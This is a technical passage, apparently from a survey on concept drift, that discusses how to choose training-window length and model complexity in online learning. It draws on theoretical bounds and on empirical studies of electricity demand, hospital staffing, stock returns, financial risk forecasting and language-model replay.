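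Starting a copy at every step and keeping them all would be slow. Hazan and Seshadhri describe two versions for exp-concave losses, which have enough curvature relative to their slope and include squared loss on a bounded range. The slower version has adaptive regret of order ln N, but its running time can grow as a power of N, while the faster version has adaptive regret of order (ln N)² and a running time that grows only as a power of ln N. For N = 1,000,000, the regrets are 14 and 191, leaving out constants. The faster version keeps only a few copies, with start times spaced further apart the further back they are, much as the window rules try only lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on.

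If the target stays constant within each of J segments, adding up the regret of the segments gives a dynamic regret of at most about J(ln N)². This matches Huang and Wang's bound for strongly convex losses, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. Hazan and Seshadhri's bound requires curvature in the loss on every example but allows the examples to be non-random, while Huang and Wang's requires random examples but curvature only in the expected loss. Huang and Wang's bound therefore covers some forms of regression that limit the influence of outliers with a loss that grows linearly for large errors.

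Similar ensembles exist for practical classifiers. For example, *Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) adds new learners when the whole ensemble does badly and removes learners that perform poorly.

### Random examples and chosen examples

Many online methods have guarantees that hold even if an adversary picks each example, whereas the window theory assumes the examples are random. The difference is large for yes/no classification. Suppose the hypotheses are thresholds between 0 and 1. The adversary first presents the input 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. Half the thresholds remain possible, so the adversary next presents the midpoint of that half and does the same. The learner errs every time, although some fixed threshold is right on every example. After 20 steps, that threshold lies in a range about a millionth wide, where random inputs would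 almost never fall.

Convex losses avoid this problem because they change gradually with the prediction, so a prediction that is off by a millionth incurs almost no loss. For classification, *Regret Minimization with Concept Drift* (Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues, 2010) studies an intermediate setting in which an adversary controls both the input distribution and the labels at each step. The benchmark is the best sequence of hypotheses that changes slowly apart from at most K large shifts. As Mohri and Muñoz Medina explain, the input distribution may change arbitrarily from one step to the next, but it can never give much probability to the region where two similar hypotheses disagree. This rules out the attack on thresholds, which needs every input to fall between two nearly identical thresholds.

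Crammer and colleagues' general method is too slow to use, so they also give a fast method for half-spaces. This is the perceptron variant compared earlier with Hanneke and colleagues' method.

In Besbes and colleagues' setting, the adversary can choose each loss in response to the learner's earlier predictions, as long as the total change stays within V.

Kuh and colleagues keep the inputs random and vary only the adversary that rotates the target line. A greedy adversary always turns the line away from the tracker's hypothesis, and a benign one turns it in a random direction at each step.

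Suppose an incremental tracker, which stores no window and changes its line only after a mistake, has just found the exact target. Against the greedy adversary, its error after i steps is iΔ, so it makes about Δτ²/2 mistakes on average in τ steps. This average reaches one at τ = √(2/Δ), so the mistake rate is of order √Δ. Against the benign adversary, the random turns partly cancel, and the error after i steps is about Δ√i. The next mistake comes after about Δ^(−2/3) steps, so the mistake rate is of order Δ^(2/3). For Δ = 0.0001, Kuh and colleagues' formulas, which assume the tracker finds the exact target after every mistake, give mistake rates of about 0.8% against the greedy adversary and 0.13% against the benign one.

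A real tracker can't find the exact target after one mistake. Kuh and colleagues' tracker turns its line just far enough to reach the misclassified example. When drift is slow, its mistake rate against the greedy adversary is only about π/2 times that of an ideal tracker that finds the target exactly, so it is still of order √Δ. ERM on the best window has the same rate apart from constants and logarithms, so for this simple class, a tracker that stores only a line loses little by not keeping old examples.

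Kuh and colleagues also trained a small neural network on a harder target, the overlap of two half-planes, using only the latest example for each update and a learning rate of 0.01. Against the greedy adversary, the network did about as well as a tracker that learned the exact target after each mistake. Against the benign adversary, it did worse than the tracker when Δ was very small, but about as well when Δ was above about 0.001. They attribute the gap to their choice of learning rate. A fixed learning rate, like a fixed window, works well only for some speeds of drift.

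### When the mistake rate can fall to zero

Besbes and colleagues prove that if V grows in proportion to N, every method's worst-case dynamic regret does too, so the average regret per step does not approach zero. Restarts with a suitable block length make the average regret approach zero when V grows more slowly than N.

In the corresponding result for classification with clean labels, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of mistakes can grow more slowly than time if the sum of the drift limits Δₜ does. To prove this, they fix the window length at M. When the target has moved little during the window, the error is at most of order (d/M) ln(M/d). Each movement affects at most M windows, so if the total movement grows more slowly than time, the number of steps with too much movement in the window does too. The long-run mistake rate is therefore at most of order (d/M) ln(M/d). Since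 this holds for every M, a learner whose window keeps growing can bring the rate to zero.

For example, suppose Δₜ = 1/√t, so the total movement grows only as 2√N. If d = 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the best window at step t gives an error of about t^(−1/4). The average mistake rate is then about 4% over the first million steps and 1.3% over the first 100 million.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for lines through the origin, and they note that the proof extends to half-spaces and boxes in higher dimensions. If the drift limit for these classes is a constant Δ > 0, an adversary can keep the mistake rate above a fixed level forever, whatever the learner does.

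## Window length on real data, and how it depends on the model

To compare windows on real data, researchers step through a historical record, predict each value using only earlier data, and add up the losses for each window length.

### Electricity demand and emergency visits

Huang and Wang ran two such tests. In the first, they predicted daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from January 2016 to October 2020, about 1,750 days. Their model was a linear regression on the same day's minimum temperature, maximum temperature, rainfall and solar exposure, so it had five coefficients including the constant. They compared their rule, which uses the longest window that passes its tests against shorter ones, with fixed windows of 1, 7, 14, 30, 180 and 365 days and with the whole archive. The best fixed window was 30 days, and the rule had about the same average loss.

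Nobody could have known in 2016 that a 30-day window would turn out best, so matching it is a useful result, even with a threshold set by hand.

A 30-day window is short for fitting five coefficients, and it may have done well partly because the model is so simple. Electricity demand tends to rise on hot days, when people use air conditioning, and on cold days, when they use heating. A straight line can't fit both, but a line fitted to the last month only has to fit the current season. If that is partly why the window did well, it helped even where the way people use electricity had not changed. A model that included squared temperatures or the time of year might have done better with a longer window.

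The second test used the weekly number of emergency visits for vomiting in New York City from January 2019 to December 2023 (260 weeks). The task was to decide how many nurses to schedule each week. Huang and Wang assumed that every three visits require one nurse, and that each missing nurse costs 0.7 and each unneeded one 0.3. With these costs, the best constant number of nurses for any set of weeks is the 70th percentile of the number needed, so ERM on a window takes that percentile over the weeks in the window.

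The fixed windows in this test were 1, 2, 4, 26, 52, 104 and 208 weeks. Huang and Wang report that indiscriminately using data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using only the previous week. Their rule cost 3% less than the best fixed window and 64% less than the worst, which therefore cost about 2.8 times as much as the rule. A hospital that knew which fixed window to choose could have had most of the benefit without the rule.

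### Why a richer model needs a longer window

In both tests the model stayed the same while the window changed, but the best window depends on the model. To see how, we can add a third term to the agnostic bound. Let a be the approximation error, which is the extra loss of the best hypothesis in the class compared with the best possible predictor. Without constants, the learner's extra loss compared with that predictor is at most about

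a + √(d/m) + mΔ.

A richer class has a larger VC dimension d, but it can fit the truth more closely, so its approximation error a is smaller. Since a doesn't depend on the window length m, the best window length is still (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), which grows as the cube root of d. A class with ten times the VC dimension therefore needs a window about 2.2 times as long.

With Δ = 0.00001, raising d from 10 to 100 lengthens the best window from about 2,900 examples to 6,300. The sum of the statistical and drift terms rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so the richer class is worthwhile only if it reduces a by more than 0.10. If the learner switches to the richer class but keeps the window at 2,900, the sum rises to 0.21, and a has to fall by more than about 0.13.

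The required improvement in fit is larger when the target drifts faster:

| Drift rate Δ | Best m, d = 10 | Best m, d = 100 | Reduction in a needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 136 | 292 | 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 2,900 | 6,300 | 0.10 |
| 0.0000001 | 63,000 | 136,000 | 0.02 |

At the fastest drift rate, the bound favours the richer class only if the simple one is almost useless, because the required error reduction of 0.47 is nearly the whole difference between random guessing and a perfect classifier. At the slowest rate, a small improvement in fit is enough.

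Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a bound with the same three parts for squared loss. For a linear model with d features, their statistical term is of order d/m instead of √(d/m), and their drift term is the largest total variation distance between the present distribution and the distribution at any step in the window.

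They illustrate the bound with a learner that gets one noisy example per step. The true relation is a straight line whose slope changes by η at each step, plus a fixed wave of height γ. A linear model can't fit the wave, so it has an approximation error of order γ². A flexible model that can fit any smooth curve has no approximation error, but with a window of m examples its statistical error falls only as m^(−2/3), compared with 1/m for the linear model. Leaving out constants, the best windows for η = 0.00001 are about 320 examples for the linear model and 1,000 for the flexible one, and the flexible model is better if the wave is higher than about 0.1. For η = 0.001, the best windows are about 32 and 63, and the flexible model is better only if the wave is higher than about 0.25.

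These windows are probably too short. The drift term in the bound grows in proportion to m, but if the slope keeps changing in one direction, the squared error from drift grows as m², as it does for the steadily rising average. With a drift term of m²η², the windows for η = 0.00001 become about 2,200 and 5,600, and the flexible model still needs the longer one.

### Choosing the model and the window together

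Capponi and colleagues tested their argument on the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios, such as food, steel and retail. They used 129 predictors, including macroeconomic factors, the returns of portfolios sorted by firm characteristics, and the industries' own previous-day returns. The data begin in September 1987, and the forecasts run from January 1990 to November 2016.

Capponi and colleagues first compared three models: a linear model and a random forest, each trained on the last 64 months, and a random forest trained on all earlier data. During each of the three recessions in the period, the linear model did better than the full-history forest in more than half of the industries. They present this as evidence that a simple model with a short window can beat a complex model with a long one.

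But this comparison changes the model and the window at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The archive also didn't contain more than 64 months of data until 1993, so all three models learned from the same months in the recession of 1990. The linear model's advantage then had nothing to do with its window. The comparison between the two forests is more informative. In several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the forest with the shorter window did better in at least half of the industries.

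In the main test, the learner chose both the model and the training window every month. The candidates were random forests and three kinds of linear model, with various settings, trained on the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months or on the whole archive. Each month, 80% of the trading days went into training and 20% into validation.

Capponi and colleagues' method, ATOMS, compares the candidates in pairs. For each pair, it chooses how far back to look in the validation data, building on Han and colleagues' adaptive validation window. It picks one candidate at random and compares it with all the others. Those that beat it go on to another round, and the process ends when a round's randomly picked candidate beats all the others left. On average, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

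The main benchmarks chose a model and training window from the same kinds of candidates, but one always used the last 32 months of validation data, another the last 128 months, and the third all of it. None of these three has a fixed training window, so the test compares ways of choosing the model and window. Two other benchmarks were cross-validation on the last 36 months and a linear model that switches between two market states. The table gives the average R² over the 17 industries, where 0 means no better than always forecasting a return of zero.

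| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All validation data | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Two market states | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

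Over the whole period, ATOMS had an R² 14% higher than the best benchmark's, an absolute difference of only 0.006. ATOMS was clearly ahead of every fixed validation window in only one of the three recessions, that of 1990, although Capponi and colleagues emphasise large gains in recessions. In the other two, the best fixed window came within 0.002 of ATOMS.

The 1990 result covers only five months, when the archive was about three years old. A validation window of 32 months then left out at most five months of the available data, yet its R² was 0.009, compared with −0.031 for all the data. From July 1990, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed, and the difference may come mostly from that month.

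The shortest validation window did best in the 1990 recession, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2007–2009. Capponi and colleagues suggest two reasons why a short window can do badly in a crisis. Returns are so volatile that a reliable comparison needs more data. Drift can also recur, so a longer window may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more than the preceding calm months do.

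They also used the monthly Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its variability, to measure the forecasts' value to an investor. When the portfolio used the size of each forecast, the ratio was 0.33 for ATOMS and 0.30 for the best benchmark. When it used only the sign, the ratios were 0.359 and 0.354, so most of ATOMS's advantage disappeared.

### Forecasting financial risk

Banks often use two measures to forecast how much they could lose on a bad day. Value at risk is a loss they expect to exceed on only a small percentage of days, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) forecast both for the S&P 500 share index from December 2006 to October 2025 in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*. They compared fixed windows of 250, 500 and 750 trading days and the full history with two adaptive rules. One was Huang and Wang's,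 and the other was Li, Lyu and Wang's own version of it, which calculates the threshold from the data instead of having it set by hand.

To calculate the threshold for a window, the rule draws many random samples of its days, refits the forecast to each sample, and measures how much worse each refitted forecast does than the original on the window's days. It sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these differences. For the share index, it samples blocks of consecutive days instead of single days, because neighbouring days depend on one another.

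The table gives the average loss of the forecasts, in percent, on a score that combines both risk measures. Lower is better.

| Method | 2006–2025 | 2008 financial crisis | COVID-19 | 2025 US tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the data | 2.26 | 3.25 | 4.05 | 2.31 |
| Huang and Wang's rule | 2.31 | 3.19 | 3.88 | 2.39 |
| 250 days | 2.36 | 3.66 | 4.18 | 2.39 |
| 500 days | 2.41 | 3.83 | 4.11 | 2.40 |
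| 750 days | 2.42 | 4.04 | 4.22 | 2.30 |
| Full history | 2.44 | 4.18 | 4.14 | 2.33 |

Over the whole period, shorter fixed windows did slightly better. Using the full history gave a loss less than 4% higher than using the 250-day window. In the 2008 crisis, the difference was 14%. In the tariff episode of 2025, the 750-day window did slightly better than either adaptive rule.

Since the shortest fixed window was the best overall, an even shorter one might have done better. But a shorter window also contains fewer of the extreme losses needed to estimate value at risk. If value at risk is the loss exceeded on 5% of days, a 250-day window contains only about 12 such days, so the statistical error is much larger than for an ordinary average. Banking rules require at least 250 observations. For expected shortfall, they also require data from a 12-month period of stress, so banks have to keep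 some old data even after their window has moved past it.

One of Li and colleagues' simulations shows how an adaptive rule can look better than it is when the fixed windows it is compared with are poorly chosen. They forecast a mean that followed a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.022, using readings with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Over 1,500 steps, the squared errors added up to about 24 for their rule, 26 for Huang and Wang's, and 42 for the 250-reading window, the best of the fixed windows they tried. But the earlier formula for a random walk gives a best window of about 39 readings, with an expected total of about 19, so a fixed window of that length would probably have beaten both rules.

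The study also measured how strongly the result of Huang and Wang's rule depends on its threshold constant:

| Constant | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 2006–2025 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.48 | 2.44 |

With a constant of 0.01, the rule did far worse than using the full history. With 0.50, it did exactly as well as the full history, presumably because it rarely rejected a long window. Only 0.03 and 0.05 gave a lower loss than the 250-day window. The main comparison used 0.05, the best of these values on the same data, so it shows the rule at its best. A forecaster in 2006 would have had to choose the constant without seeing these results.

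Calculating the threshold from the data doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the user still chooses the percentile. In a simulation with one jump, raising the percentile from the 80th to the 99th roughly halved the total error in forecasts of the mean, from 24.9 to 11.9, but increased the total error in forecasts of value at risk from 4.7 to 7.3.

### A neural network with windows from 100 to 2,000

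The models so far are retrained from scratch whenever the window moves. Neural networks often continue training from their previous state, so they can retain something from examples that have left the window. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, used such a network to find unusual observations in a data stream. The network learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary inputs, and it flags an input as an anomaly if the reconstruction is poor.

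The training windows held 100, 500, 800, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Before the drift, the length made little difference, mainly because the network had already learned from 2,000 normal examples. After an abrupt change, the network with a window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the one with 100, but it eventually performed best. The network with a window of 1,000 came second and adapted considerably faster than the one with 2,000.

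This fits the theory, but part of the delay may come from the training schedule. In their method, a network updates only once per window length, so with a window of 2,000, its first update may come as late as 2,000 steps after the change. A learner could keep the long window and update more often.

Li and colleagues combined ten networks with windows of between 1,000 and 3,000 examples to avoid relying on one length. Their full method also discards all ten and trains new ones when enough drift detectors raise an alarm. In two experiments with only one detector, a false alarm caused a clear drop in performance, because the replacements had learned from far fewer examples. The study gives less evidence about natural drift, because Li and colleagues created the change themselves in most of its real datasets, for example by swapping handwritten digits or multiplying every feature of credit card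 transactions by 0.1.

### Old data and large neural networks

One objection to short windows is that large neural networks benefit from old data even when the target has drifted. Much of what such a network learns is how to represent its inputs, such as the shapes in an image or the grammar of a sentence, and these features can remain useful when the correct answers change.

A rough calculation shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose a model's features have complexity 1,000 and its final layer, which turns features into predictions, has complexity 10. Suppose the right features never change, while the right final layer drifts with Δ = 0.00001. If the learner fits the whole model to one window, the best length is about 13,600 examples, and the statistical and drift terms add up to 0.41. If it fits the features to an archive of 1,000,000 examples and only the final layer to the last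 2,900, the total is about 0.12, with 0.03 from the features and 0.09 from the final layer. This assumes that the errors of the two parts add up and that old examples are enough to find the right features.

So old data can hurt one part of a model and help another. RIDER also reused old features in its test on school portraits.

Language models learn from many years of text. *TiC-LM* (2025) studies how to keep them up to date, using 114 successive snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive. One method continued training on each new snapshot and mixed in a fixed share of older text, a technique called replay. On general web text, with a suitable schedule for the size of the training steps, this method reached about the same loss as retraining from scratch while using 2.6 times less computation. Replay was crucial for preventing forgetting on general web text, but less important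 in specific domains such as Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and software documentation.

These results support replaying old text instead of dropping it. Replay can also give old text less weight. Suppose half of the training text in the hundredth round comes from the newest snapshot and the other half comes equally from the 99 earlier ones. Each earlier snapshot then makes up only about 0.5% of that round's text. RIDER's best weights have a similar shape when the drift keeps returning to an average.

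The case for replay depends on what the model is for. A general language model has to answer questions about the past, so a test of forgetting measures something its users need, whereas a spam filter doesn't have to recognise scams that nobody sends any more. Old text is also less misleading than an old label, because an article from 2015 is still a correct example of what people wrote in 2015. Its content often reveals its date, so the model can learn how the right continuation depends on the date. The weather forecasters did something similar by making the calendar date an input.
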